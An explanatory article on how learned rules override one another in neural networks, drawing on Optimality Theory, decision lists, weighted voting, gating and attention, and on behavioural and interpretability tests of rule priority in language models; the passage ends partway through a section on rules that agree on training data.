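# How neural networks represent rules that override one another, and how such overrides are detected

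## What does it mean for one learned rule to override another?

A neural network computes its outputs from many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Programmers do not write rules into the network, but researchers still use the word "rule" for a pattern in how it maps some inputs to outputs, whether or not the network stores that pattern as a statement. These rules can conflict. For example, a language model, which is a network that predicts the next word of a text, may answer most questions from facts it learned in training but follow a document in the prompt when the document contradicts those facts. The rule of following the document then overrides the rule of answering from learned facts, and the output alone may not show how.

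Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks, and they look for the internal causes of such overrides. Whether a network behaves as if its rules were ranked is a separate question from whether anything inside it represents the ranking. A small example from linguistics shows the difference clearly, because its rules and their ranking are both written down.

### A ranking of four constraints

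In *Optimality Theory*, Prince and Smolensky (1993) argued that the constraints in a grammar conflict heavily, so the actual words of a language routinely violate many of them. They treated a grammar as a set of constraints ranked to resolve these conflicts. Each input has a large set of candidate outputs. The highest-ranked constraint eliminates every candidate that does worse on it than the best one does, the next constraint does the same with the remaining candidates, and so on down the ranking. A lower constraint therefore decides only between candidates that tie on all the higher ones.

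McCoy, Grant and colleagues (2020), in *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning*, give a compact case with four constraints on syllables. Onset favours syllables that begin with a consonant. NoCoda favours syllables that end in a vowel (a coda is the consonant material that closes a syllable). NoInsertion and NoDeletion penalise adding sounds to the input and dropping sounds from it. Take the input "kep". Three candidates matter, with periods for syllable edges and a cross for each violation:

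| Candidate | NoInsertion | NoDeletion | NoCoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| .kep. | | | × |
| .ke. | | × | |
| .ke.pa. | × | | |

If NoInsertion and NoDeletion both outrank NoCoda, NoInsertion eliminates .ke.pa. and NoDeletion eliminates .ke., so .kep. wins even though it has a coda. If NoCoda ranks highest instead, it eliminates .kep., and the winner depends on which of the other two constraints ranks lowest. The winner is .ke. if NoDeletion is lowest and .ke.pa. if NoInsertion is lowest. Onset has no effect on this input because every syllable in the table begins with a consonant.

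The ranking is strict. Prince and Smolensky, in *Optimality*, a 1997 article in *Science*, work through the invented word "batak", which comes out as "bata" where NoCoda outranks the constraint against deletion and as "batak" where the order is the reverse. Longer words with more closed syllables change nothing, because no number of violations lower down can make up for one higher up. (Numerical weights can reproduce any such ranking, as Pater, Bhatt and Potts (2007), in *Linguistic Optimization*, point out, but weights also let several weak constraints win together, which strict domination forbids.)

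### Where the low constraint decides

Optimality Theory predicts that a language that keeps the final consonant of "kep" still has NoCoda in its grammar, and that the constraint's effect should appear wherever the higher constraints leave a tie. An observer with only a list of words like "kep" might conclude that the grammar lacks the constraint, because it seems to do nothing in them. Linguists call its appearance in ties the emergence of the unmarked, where "unmarked" means the simpler of two structures. McCarthy and Prince named the effect in *The Emergence of the Unmarked* (1994) and showed it in words that languages form by copying part of a root.

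Their first case is Nootka, a Wakashan language whose syllables can end in consonants. One pattern of word formation puts a copy of the root's beginning in front of the root, and that copy never ends in a consonant. For example, the root *čims-*, in a word for "hunting bear", takes the prefix *či-* and not *čim-*. The higher-ranked constraints, which are against deletion and insertion, match an output against the stored form of the word. The copy has no stored form of its own, so leaving out the *m* deletes nothing, and the candidates with *či-* and *čim-* tie. The next constraint, NoCoda, favours *či-* because it doesn't end in a consonant. Another constraint, Max, requires the copy to be complete and would favour *čim-*, but in Nootka it ranks below NoCoda, so it doesn't affect the choice.

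Balangao, an Austronesian language, shows the same effect more narrowly. Its prefix copies two syllables but drops the final consonant of the second, so *tagtag* yields *tagta-*. McCarthy and Prince derive this from one more constraint, ranked above NoCoda, which requires the copied material to be an unbroken stretch of the original. Dropping the first *g* as well would leave a gap in that stretch. NoCoda therefore affects only the last syllable of this kind of prefix, where no stronger constraint decides the outcome.

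Nootka also has a copying pattern that this ranking does not fit, in which the whole root is repeated with its codas. McCarthy and Prince provisionally ranked another constraint above NoCoda to cover it, but left the matter open. An analyst who is free to add constraints can fit a ranking to many patterns, so one successful fit is modest evidence that the ranking is real.

The same ranking can also give opposite results in two tasks. In Prince and Smolensky's account of early child language, constraints that favour simple structures outrank those that favour faithfulness to the word, so a child trying to say "bat" says "ta". When the child hears "bat", however, the pronunciation is fixed and the candidates are the different words it might stand for. These candidates all share the same pronunciation, so they tie on the structural constraints, and the lower-ranked faithfulness constraints pick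 out the right word.

### Defaults, exceptions and overrides

English word order is a more familiar example of rules overriding one another. The basic order is subject, verb, object. In "what did John see?" the object comes first because a constraint that puts question words at the front overrides the basic order. In "who saw what?" the second question word stays after the verb because a still stronger principle of English clause structure rules out "who what saw?".

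The basic order is a default rule, meaning that it determines the output when no stronger rule applies. The question-word rule is an exception, meaning that it applies in fewer contexts and takes precedence over the default there. An override occurs when two rules both apply, call for different outputs, and one of them determines the result. "What did John see?" contains an override, but "Who saw John?" does not, because the subject is also the question word and both rules put it first. No number of sentences like the second can show which rule is stronger. A priority ordering ranks rules by which one wins when they conflict.

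A pattern's frequency is a poor guide to its rank, because a default need not be the most common pattern. The default is the most common pattern in English word order. In Nootka, the preference for open syllables is the default in the sense just given, but its effect appears mainly in copies, and the constraints that override it govern the rest of the vocabulary.

"Conditional behaviour" is a weaker term than any of these. It means only that outputs follow one pattern in some contexts and another elsewhere, whatever the cause. At least three arrangements could produce the Nootka facts.

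One arrangement is a ranking, as above, in which the preference for open syllables is active everywhere and usually loses. Another is a condition that selects between rules. A system could test whether a syllable belongs to a copy, run a trimming procedure if it does, and build an ordinary syllable if it does not. The two procedures never conflict because only one of them runs. The linguist Donca Steriade proposed an account of copying close to this in 1988, in which a full copy is made and then shortened by truncation operations that ordinary syllable-building does not use. A third arrangement is a memorised list that stores every root beside its copied form.

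McCarthy and Prince objected that the truncation account doesn't connect the open syllables in copies to languages' general preference for open syllables. A single constraint covers both. This is a reasonable argument about human grammar, but it has less force for a particular trained network, which may well contain two separate procedures where one would have been enough.

Testing the system on a new root shows whether it has memorized a list, because a list has no entry for that root. This test can't distinguish a ranking from a condition, because both produce the same copy. Distinguishing them requires changing the stronger rule and observing the weaker one. If the system uses a ranking, removing the constraint against deletion should make final consonants disappear throughout the vocabulary, so that "kep" becomes "ke", because the preference against them was always active. If the system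 uses a condition, damaging the ordinary procedure may garble ordinary words, but there is no reason for it to make them end in vowels, because the trimming procedure still runs only on copies.

### Conforming to a rule and representing it

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for single rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) takes up Martin Davies's 1990 account of three grades of relation between a system and a rule. The lowest grade is conformity, which means that the system's inputs and outputs match what the rule describes. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might conform to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules, but the rule that matched its answer would still only describe its behaviour. The highest grade is explicit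 representation, as when a database contains the statement "Paris is the capital of France" and a program looks it up.

Davies's middle grade is tacit knowledge, in which a single internal cause mediates all the transitions that the rule covers, though the rule is not stated anywhere in the system. He called this cause a causal common factor. Suppose a network completes many differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If one internal structure produces all of those answers, the network has tacit knowledge of the fact. If it memorised each prompt with its answer, each answer has a separate cause. The two networks may give the same outputs, but intervening on their internal structure distinguishes them, because changing the shared structure alters every answer about the tower, whereas changing one memorised pair alters only that answer.

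Davies himself denied that networks could have tacit knowledge. A network encodes the same word somewhat differently in each context, so he thought the relevant inputs had no shared property that would send them all through one cause. Budding replies that similarity can be enough, since language models place inputs with similar meanings near one another and appear to process them in similar ways. Her evidence is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited weights in the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to paraphrases and left most unrelated facts unchanged. Budding rightly treats this evidence as preliminary. Neither effect was complete, and Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which weakens the claim that the experiment had found the cause.

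The philosopher W. V. Quine asked in 1970 what makes one set of grammatical rules the real one if several sets describe a speaker's behaviour equally well and the speaker states none of them. The same problem arises with the syllable constraints. Four constraints have 24 possible orderings, but McCoy and colleagues count only 8 distinct mappings from inputs to outputs, so someone who knew every output of the system would still not know its ranking. Swapping Onset and NoCoda at the bottom of the order, for instance, changes no output, because the two never conflict there.

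Davies's grades concern one rule at a time, so they do not cover the added difficulty of overrides. A network might have tacit knowledge of two rules, with an identifiable cause for each, and one might override the other only because its effect on the output is larger. Nothing in such a network would represent the fact that one rule outranks the other. In Optimality Theory on paper, by contrast, the ranking is a separate list. A linguist can swap two entries in it without changing the constraints and get "batak" instead of "bata".

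The counterpart in a network would be an explicit ordering, meaning an internal variable that represents the relative rank of rules independently of their content. Changing this variable would change which rule wins. This standard is lower than Davies's explicit representation, because the variable need not be a legible statement, but higher than tacit knowledge of the two rules. The variable must be independent of content because a component that flips the outcome of one conflict may represent only the strength of one rule. A variable that represents rank should have the same effect when other rules occupy the same positions.

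Behaviour alone cannot settle whether such a variable exists, so answering that question requires examining the network's internals. McCoy and colleagues, who trained networks on languages of this kind, acknowledged that the ranking mechanism "could not be directly observed in our model's behavior" and instead tested for its consequences, such as a bias towards languages with a consistent ranking.

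### The parts of a transformer and four tools

Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. The model then assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token. The logit difference is the score for one candidate output minus the score for another, and it is a convenient measure of which of two conflicting rules is prevailing. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour.

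Four tools recur in the research, all of which work on activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the corresponding one from another input. Researchers call this interchange intervention when it tests a stated causal model. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations during generation to change the network's behaviour.

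## What forms could a priority ordering take inside a network?

A trained network could make one rule override another in at least five ways. Rules can influence the output with different weights. A stronger rule can switch off a weaker one through a gate. Rules from different places in the input can compete for an attention head's fixed total of attention. The network can memorise the outcome of each conflict as a separate case. It can also represent each rule's rank as a variable and compare the ranks, which would be an explicit ordering. These five mechanisms can produce the same output on every training example and still respond differently when a researcher removes a rule, sets several rules against one, or pairs two rules that never appeared together in training.

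### A ranked list as a weighted vote

Computer scientists study ranked rules in a simple form called a decision list, which Klivans and Servedio, in *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, describe as essentially a nested if-then-else statement. A decision list has a sequence of conditions, each with its own output, and one more output for inputs that meet none of them. The earliest condition that an input meets decides the result. A mail filter might use this list:

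1. If the sender is in the address book, deliver the message.
2. If the message has an attachment, block it.
3. If the message contains a link, block it.
4. Otherwise, deliver it.

A network can compute the same list by adding weights. The address-book rule adds 4 to a total when it applies, the attachment rule subtracts 2, and the link rule subtracts 1. A constant of 0.5 supplies the default, and the filter delivers the message if the total is positive. A message from a known sender with both an attachment and a link scores 4 − 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the filter delivers it. Each of the weights 4, 2 and 1 exceeds the sum of those below it, so no group of lower rules can outweigh a higher one, as strict domination requires.

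If the weights are instead 3, 2 and 2, a known sender still beats an attachment alone or a link alone, with a total of 1.5 in each case. But when a known sender's message has both, the total is 3 − 2 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the filter blocks it. This is weighted competition, in which the largest total wins and weak rules can combine against a strong one. Testing the rules only two at a time would show the same winners in both filters.

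Linguists have argued over the same difference. Harmonic Grammar is a relative of Optimality Theory that weights constraints instead of ranking them. *Statistical learning theory and linguistic typology* (Enguehard, Flemming and Magri) gives an example with three weighted penalties: 3 for changing where in the mouth a consonant is formed, 2 for leaving two neighbouring consonants with different places, and 2 for pronouncing a *g*. The word "akta" stays as it is, because keeping it has a penalty of 2 and changing it to "atta" would have a penalty of 3. Keeping "agda" would have a penalty of 4, so it becomes "adda", with a penalty of 3. Only the *g* changes, a pattern that linguists have found in no language. No ranking of the three constraints can produce it, since a ranking that protects the *k* in "akta" also protects the *g* in "agda".

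Weights can also produce a combination of outcomes that no single ranking allows, even though each outcome is possible under some ranking. Bane and Riggle (2010) call this a cartel in *The typological consequences of weighted constraints*. In their example, the penalty is 3 for deleting a sound, 4 for a syllable without an initial consonant, and 1 for a final consonant. A lone vowel is deleted because the penalty is 3 for deleting it and 4 for keeping it. A vowel followed by a consonant survives because the total penalty is 5 for keeping both sounds and 6 for deleting them. A ranking that preserved both sounds would have to put the constraint against deletion above the other two, which would also preserve the lone vowel. An observer has to compare the two inputs to notice the cartel.

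Weighted competition permits many more behaviours than ranking does. With five syllable constraints, Bane and Riggle counted 12 possible languages under ranking and 23 under weighting. With a published set of word-stress constraints and words of up to eight syllables, they counted 152 stress systems under ranking and 36,846 under weighting. They attribute most of the difference in stress systems to constraints that can be violated more times in longer words.

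### How large the weights have to be

Some decision lists require rapid growth like that of the doubling sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. The standard example is the function ODD-MAX-BIT. Its input is a row of n zeros and ones, and its output is +1 if the rightmost 1 is in an even position and −1 if it is in an odd position. A row of all zeros gives +1. Each position acts as a rule, positions further right rank higher, and neighbouring rules always give opposite outputs.

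In this function, a rule has to outweigh only the lower rules that disagree with it, so the weights don't quite have to double from one rule to the next. The smallest whole-number weights that work are 2, 2, 4, 6, 10 and 16, where each weight after the second is the sum of the previous two. The twentieth rule needs a weight of at least 13,530 (author's calculation).

Richard Beigel proved a more general lower bound in 1994 that covers polynomials, which may multiply inputs together before weighting them. The degree d of a polynomial is the largest number of inputs it multiplies in one term, so a plain vote has degree 1. Podolskii and Proskurin (2022) state the bound in *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists*: if the sign of a degree-d polynomial with whole-number coefficients gives the right answer on every input to ODD-MAX-BIT, then the absolute values of its coefficients sum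 to at least 2^(c·n/d²), where c is a positive constant. For a plain vote, this is exponential in n, the number of rules.

Raising the degree lowers the bound sharply. With a thousand rules, n/d² is 1,000 for a plain vote but 10 for a polynomial that multiplies up to ten inputs together. Podolskii and Proskurin proved that weights matching this bound are enough for every decision list if the degree is below roughly the cube root of n. A network can thus implement strict ranking with either large weights or interactions between its inputs.

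The total weight needed also falls if few conditions hold at once, as is likely in a system with many specialised rules. Podolskii and Proskurin showed that if at most k conditions hold on any input, a polynomial of degree proportional to √k needs a total weight of only n raised to a power proportional to √k. At lower degrees, the exponential bound still applies to some lists.

In linguistics, a single word can violate the same constraint many times, which makes strict ranking even harder to imitate with weights. Biró (2017), in *OT grammars don't count, but make errors*, studied Harmonic Grammars in which the constraint of rank k has weight q^k. Suppose one candidate violates the lowest constraint four times and its rival violates the next constraint up once. Under strict ranking, the first candidate wins. Under the weights, it loses when q = 3, because its penalty is 12 and its rival's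 is 9, but wins when q = 5, because the penalties are then 20 and 25.

Biró proved that for any single input, every sufficiently large q gives the same result as the ranking. q is large enough if q − 1 exceeds the number of times the ranking's winner violates any one constraint. Let f be the rank of the constraint that decides against a rival candidate. The rival's extra violation of that constraint adds at least q^f to its penalty, while its advantage on the lower constraints is less than (q − 1)(q + q² + … + q^(f−1)), which equals q^f − q, so the ranking's winner still has the smaller total penalty.

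However, the necessary q depends on the input. Biró describes weighted grammars as converging to the ranked one "pointwise" as q grows, meaning input by input. If the number of violations is unlimited, a single q may not work for all inputs. Bane and Riggle also note that weights usually cannot simulate a ranking on every possible input. A network with fixed weights could therefore follow a ranking perfectly on short inputs but deviate from it on long ones.

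When constraints are ranked by weight, the ranking is also hard to recover from the network's connections. Biró describes how a constraint can correspond to a pattern of connection strengths in a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units settle towards a state of low energy. The network's connection strengths are the weighted sum of these patterns. In one of his examples, a constraint with weight 3 contributes a strength of 1 to a connection and a constraint with weight 2 contributes −0.5, so the connection's strength is 3 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 2. The network contains only this total, which many other combinations of constraints and weights would also give. Blutner's *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* established a related correspondence between Hopfield networks, which also settle into stable states, and systems of default rules with numerical weights.

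### Gates

A gate removes the weaker rule from the competition, so the stronger rule has nothing to outvote. Take three ranked conditions, and let c₁, c₂ and c₃ be 1 when the corresponding condition holds and 0 when it does not. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the outputs of the three rules and b₄ the default. The decision list then equals:

b₁c₁ + b₂c₂(1 − c₁) + b₃c₃(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) + b₄(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)

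The factors in brackets multiply each rule's term by 1 if no higher rule applies and by 0 otherwise. If all three conditions hold, the first term is b₁ and the others are zero, so the lower two rules have no effect even if they agree with each other. Podolskii and Proskurin begin one of their proofs from a formula of this kind. A longer list adds more factors, but no multiplier exceeds 1. The formula keeps its weights small by using a higher degree, since the lowest terms multiply many inputs together.

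A network can get the same effect without long chains of multiplication. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output the sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each rule gets one unit, with a connection of +1 from its own condition and −1 from every higher condition. The unit for the third rule computes c₃ − c₁ − c₂, which is positive only if the third condition holds and the other two do not. One more unit, with a constant input of 1 and a connection of −1 from every condition, supplies the default. Together these units can compute any decision list using connections of size 1 (author's calculation). Beigel's bound does not rule this out, because a low-degree polynomial cannot set negative sums to zero.

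A negative vote lowers the score of an output that other components promote, as some attention heads in trained language models do, and it can leave those components fully active. A gate instead acts earlier and prevents the weaker rule from contributing. Real gates may close only partway. If a gate multiplies a weaker rule's contribution by 0.1 instead of 0, a tenth of it remains, and enough of these remainders could together outweigh the stronger rule.

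Logicians built networks with gates well before researchers could look for gates in trained networks. Leitgeb's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning by Inhibition Nets II* describes inhibition nets, whose nodes are either on or off. A node can excite another node or block the connection between two others. The connections have no weights, and a block always overrides the excitation it acts on.

His example has four nodes. Node 1 excites nodes 2 and 3, and node 4 blocks the connection from node 1 to node 2. Switching on node 1 alone leads to a stable state with nodes 1, 2 and 3 active. Switching on nodes 1 and 4 together leads to a stable state with nodes 1, 3 and 4 active. If node 1 stood for "bird", node 2 for "flies", node 3 for "has feathers" and node 4 for "penguin", then "bird" alone would activate both "flies" and "has feathers", while "bird" and "penguin" together would activate only "has feathers".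 Because the block acts on the connection and not on node 2 itself, another node could still activate "flies".

Logicians call an inference nonmonotonic if adding a premise can remove a conclusion. Leitgeb proved that each of several standard systems of nonmonotonic logic has a matching class of inhibition nets, which draw exactly the inferences the system allows. This shows that very simple networks can reason with defaults and exceptions, but not that training would produce such a network. The network has a separate inhibitory connection for each override and no general representation of rank.

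The order of the blocks also affects whether a net settles. Leitgeb proved that a finite net without cycles settles into exactly one stable state for each input. In a net with cycles, two nodes that each block the other's source of activation can switch on and off together indefinitely.

Other work started from rules with stated priorities and translated them into a network. *Metalevel priorities and neural networks* (Broda, Garcez and Gabbay, 2005) addressed priorities at the metalevel, which are stated about the rules rather than within them. Boella, Colombo Tosatto and colleagues developed a system that turns rules about obligations into a network, which can then learn further from examples. If two such rules can apply together and one has priority, their method adds a condition to the weaker rule that keeps it inactive whenever the stronger one is active. The original theory states the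 priority separately, but the network retains it only as this extra condition, so a researcher who examined the network would find the condition but might not find a ranking of the rules.

### Competition through attention

An attention head can turn small differences in score into large differences in weight. The head computes a score for each earlier token position, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights that sum to 1. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding a fixed amount to a score therefore multiplies its weight, relative to the others, by a fixed factor.

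Suppose three positions carry competing rules and have scores of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so that each step is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Softmax gives them weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the same 4:2:1 ratio as in the mail filter. Steps of 1 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and steps of 3 give about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. With ten rules and steps of 0.69, the scores span only about 6.2, yet the top rule's weight is 512 times the bottom one's. If each rule occupies one position, the top rule outweighs all the lower ones combined whenever each step is at least the natural logarithm of 2 (author's calculation).

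An attention head therefore doesn't have to store the exponential weights that a plain vote needs. Its scores only have to rise in proportion to rank, because the softmax exponentiates them, with e raised to the size of the step in place of the q in Biró's q^k. This scheme has the same weakness, because each occurrence of a rule receives its own share of attention. At any finite step, enough occurrences of the lower rule will outweigh the higher one. At a step of 3, for example, one occurrence of the higher rule has about 20 times the weight of one occurrence of the lower rule, so 21 occurrences of the lower rule outweigh it (author's calculation).

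These figures describe one head's attention weights, not the final output. The head multiplies each weight by a vector from the corresponding position, so a rule with a small weight but a large vector can still have a large effect. Later layers can also amplify or cancel the head's output.

### Memorised cases and explicit ranks

A network can behave as if it ranked its rules without having any general means of resolving conflicts. It might have memorised what to do when an attachment comes from a known sender, and separately what to do when a link does. Ten rules give 1,013 combinations of two or more, 45 of them pairs. If most combinations never occur in training, memorising the rest takes little of a large network's capacity.

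A table of memorised pairs can contain a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gates can also produce a cycle, since each gate concerns one pair. Fixed votes with one weight per rule can't, because A's weight would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's. A cycle in the network's behaviour would therefore be good evidence against a single scale of strength. The absence of a cycle is weaker evidence for such a scale, because a network trained on ranked examples would learn ranked outcomes however it stored them.

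In an explicit ordering, each active rule would have a rank value, and a comparison shared by all the rules would select the one with the highest value. Swapping the values of two rules would then reverse which one overrides the other, but each rule would still work alone.

An attention head could compare the priorities of rules. If the vectors at different positions encoded rank along one shared direction, whatever the rules were about, and the head's scores increased along that direction, the head would be using an explicit ordering. A head whose scores depended on the rules' subjects instead might show the same attention pattern on familiar rules. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to change the encoded rank while holding the content fixed.

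### Does learning favour a strict ranking?

The forms differ in how easily a network could learn them, and the theoretical results for weighted votes are mixed. Klivans and Servedio discuss Winnow, a learning algorithm that keeps a weighted vote and multiplies its weights up or down after each mistake. Its guaranteed limit on mistakes grows with the square of the total weight. Since a decision list of k rules can need weights exponential in k, Winnow may need a number of examples exponential in k. Decision lists themselves don't require that many. A brute-force method that tracks every list consistent with the examples so far needs only about k·log n examples for n inputs, although it takes far too long to run on long lists.

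Enguehard and colleagues argue that strict domination makes grammars easier to learn. They treat a grammar as a weighted vote between two candidate pronunciations, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. The margin is the smallest lead by which the correct candidate wins on any training example. Earlier comparisons used a coarser measure of learning complexity, the VC dimension, and found no difference between ranked and weighted grammars. Enguehard and colleagues instead use a 2005 result by Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko, which bounds the error on new examples using the margin and how quickly the weights fall off. If the weights fall off exponentially, a few constraints hold most of the weight, so the vote behaves as though it had fewer constraints. As the margin δ approaches zero, the general bound grows like 1/δ², but the bound for exponential weights grows only logarithmically.

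The advantage depends on the margin not shrinking, and steep weights tend to shrink it. The lead in the closest contest is 1 out of a total of 7 with weights of 4, 2 and 1, but only 1 out of 1,023 with ten weights doubling from 1 to 512 (author's calculation). The theory alone therefore does not show which kind of grammar is easier to learn.

To test the argument, Enguehard and colleagues ran simulations comparing ranked grammars with grammars that only weights can produce. They compared 37 ranked grammars with 26 weighted-only ones for vowel harmony, and 12 with 13 for syllable structure. For each grammar and training-set size, they drew 250 random training sets, found the weights with the largest margin, and measured the errors. On average, the learner made fewer errors on the ranked grammars at every training-set size. The pattern was less clear for vowel harmony, where several of the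 hardest grammars were ranked. Enguehard and colleagues suggest that these grammars may need more constraints to be active.

However, Enguehard and colleagues also found that a learner limited to exponentially decaying weights did slightly worse than the unrestricted learner, even on ranked grammars. Its steep weights left a very small margin. The unrestricted learner could choose whichever weights fit the examples by the widest margin, and such weights need not make every rule outweigh all the rules below it combined. A network trained on examples from a strict ranking might likewise learn weights that let several lower rules together outweigh a higher one. It would look ranked until those rules combined in a way the training set never covered. This result is only suggestive for deep networks, because the simulated learners were given a few constraints in advance, whereas a deep network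 has to find the rules as well as their strengths.

### What each form predicts

Four interventions distinguish the five forms: ablating the winning rule, setting several lower-ranked rules against a higher-ranked one, pairing two known rules for the first time, and swapping the ranks of two rules without changing their content.

For gates, the result of ablation depends on what the researcher removes. Suppose the address-book rule both delivers mail and switches off the attachment rule. Removing only its vote for delivery leaves the attachment rule off, so neither rule determines the output. Removing its condition also turns the attachment rule back on, and the filter blocks the message. In a plain weighted vote, removing the winner's vote lets the attachment rule win. In an attention head, excluding the winning position before the softmax changes weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 to 2/3 and 1/3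 for the remaining two positions. Deleting only what the head copied from the winning position leaves the other weights at 2/7 and 1/7.

The table gives predictions for pure versions of each form. A network may combine forms, for instance by selecting one rule with attention and suppressing another with a gate.

| Form | The winner is ablated | Lower rules combine | Two known rules meet for the first time | Ranks are swapped |
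|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded weights | The remaining votes decide at once, at their previous strengths | They can win, unless each weight exceeds the sum of those below it | The rule with the larger weight wins, as earlier conflicts predict | Requires rescaling both rules, which also changes their strength against every other rule |
| Gates | Lower rules stay off if only the winner's output goes; the next rule takes over if its gating signal goes too | No effect while the gate is fully closed | The override occurs only if a gate already covers this pair | Requires removing one gate and building the reverse one |
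| Competition through attention | The other positions gain weight if the winner leaves the softmax | Enough positions can outweigh the top one | The position with the higher score wins, if scores carry over to the new context | Exchanging the scores reverses the weights in that head |
| Separate memorised cases | The memorised answer fails, and other cases stay intact | The result depends on whether training included that combination | No reliable winner | There is no rank to swap, so each case needs its own edit |
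| Explicit rank variable | The next-ranked rule takes over | No effect if the comparison selects only the highest rank | The higher-ranked rule wins | Exchanging the two values reverses the winner, and does so for other rules too |

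## How can behaviour reveal a rule that usually loses?

A rule that usually loses has little effect on ordinary outputs, so an experimenter has to look for inputs where its effect would show. In the mail filter, the address-book rule and the attachment rule conflict when a known sender sends an attachment. If the filter delivers the message, the attachment rule either lost or does not exist. A message with an attachment from a stranger can tell these apart, because the address-book rule doesn't apply to it. If the filter blocks that message but delivers a stranger's message without an attachment, the attachment rule exists and usually loses to the address-book rule.

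Testing for a rule that usually loses takes two steps. The first uses conflict inputs, on which the candidate rules give different outputs, to find which rule wins. The second uses inputs to which the winning rule doesn't apply, to find whether the losing rule affects the output.

### Conflict inputs and silent inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) applies the first step to networks that classify sequences of parentheses as true or false. A network could learn that every closing parenthesis must match an earlier opening one (the nested rule), or only that there must be as many opening parentheses as closing ones (the equal-count rule). The two rules give different answers for "())(", which has two of each but whose third character has no earlier opening parenthesis left to match. A network that answers "false" to every sequence in a test set of this kind has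 learned the nested rule, and one that always answers "true" has learned the equal-count rule.

The second step is impossible here because the equal-count rule gives an answer for every sequence, so there is no input to which only the nested rule applies. If a network had learned both rules and the equal-count rule always overrode the nested one, it would give the same outputs as a network that had learned only the equal-count rule.

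*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which follows rules through the training of language models, tests pronoun choice on neutral prompts and on prompts with a feminine cue. On the neutral prompts, it measures the logit for "he" minus the logit for "she", and a positive value shows a default of "he". On the cued prompts, it measures "she" minus "he", and a positive value shows that the cue has overridden the default. If both values are positive, the default is still present and loses only when the cue appears.

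The study also tests inputs on which a rule and its default agree. A run counts as valid only if accuracy on these inputs ends at at least 0.8 and has fallen by less than 0.15 from its peak. Without this control, a network getting worse at everything could look like one that had lost a particular rule.

### From pairwise contests to a ranking

With more than two rules, an experimenter can test every pair and record which rule wins. If every pair has a winner and the results contain no cycle, exactly one ranking fits them, with the rule that wins most often at the top. Checking every group of three rules is enough to rule out cycles, because any longer cycle implies a cycle among three of the rules. But pairwise results cannot establish strict domination, because several lower-ranked rules may together override a rule that beats each of them alone.

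Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ran such contests between seven moral principles. They showed five language models pairs of short descriptions of violations, each of a different principle, and asked which violation was worse. They ran twelve sets of contests on each model, covering six levels of severity and both orders of presentation. They measured the probability that the model gave each answer in the first token of its reply.

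In 36 of the 60 sets, one ranking fitted every pair, meaning the higher principle received at least half the probability. Seven principles form 21 pairs, which allow about 2.1 million patterns of winners. Only 5,040 of these fit a ranking (author's calculation), so coin flips would almost never produce one. But the rankings were weak and unstable. Only 8 sets still fitted when the higher principle had to receive at least 90% of the probability. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The model Grok, for example, ranked violations of physical care worst of the seven in one order and sixth worst in the other.

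Averaging hid this instability. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over its twelve sets, four of the five models fitted a single ranking, but for three of them that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Suppose, for example, that in one set A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.9, while C beats A with probability 0.6. In another set, A beats C with probability 0.9, while C beats B and B beats A, each with probability 0.6. Both sets contain a cycle, but on average A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.65, which is a consistent ranking.

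Pooling can also do the opposite and create a cycle from consistent rankings. Suppose a system uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose that something similar explains the cycles in language models' choices. In their experiments, the model GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

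Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of 50 items. In nearly all cases, a single scale of scores with independent random noise could not explain the models' inconsistent choices, even when they held the wording and presentation order fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. Wasson and colleagues tested the related idea that a model draws each answer from one of several rankings, and it fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. The two results are compatible because a mixture can predict better than one ranking without fitting exactly, and Chawla and colleagues also allowed for random answers within each ranking. They describe the models as behaving "as if" they had several orderings and make no claim about the mechanism. A cycle is therefore evidence against one fixed ranking, but the network may be switching between several.

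### Rules that agree on every training example

Testing which rule wins requires inputs on which the rules disagree, and ordinary text may contain very few. For example, when a document updates a fact, the latest value is often the one it states least frequently. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, built an artificial language in which recency and rarity always indicate the same value.

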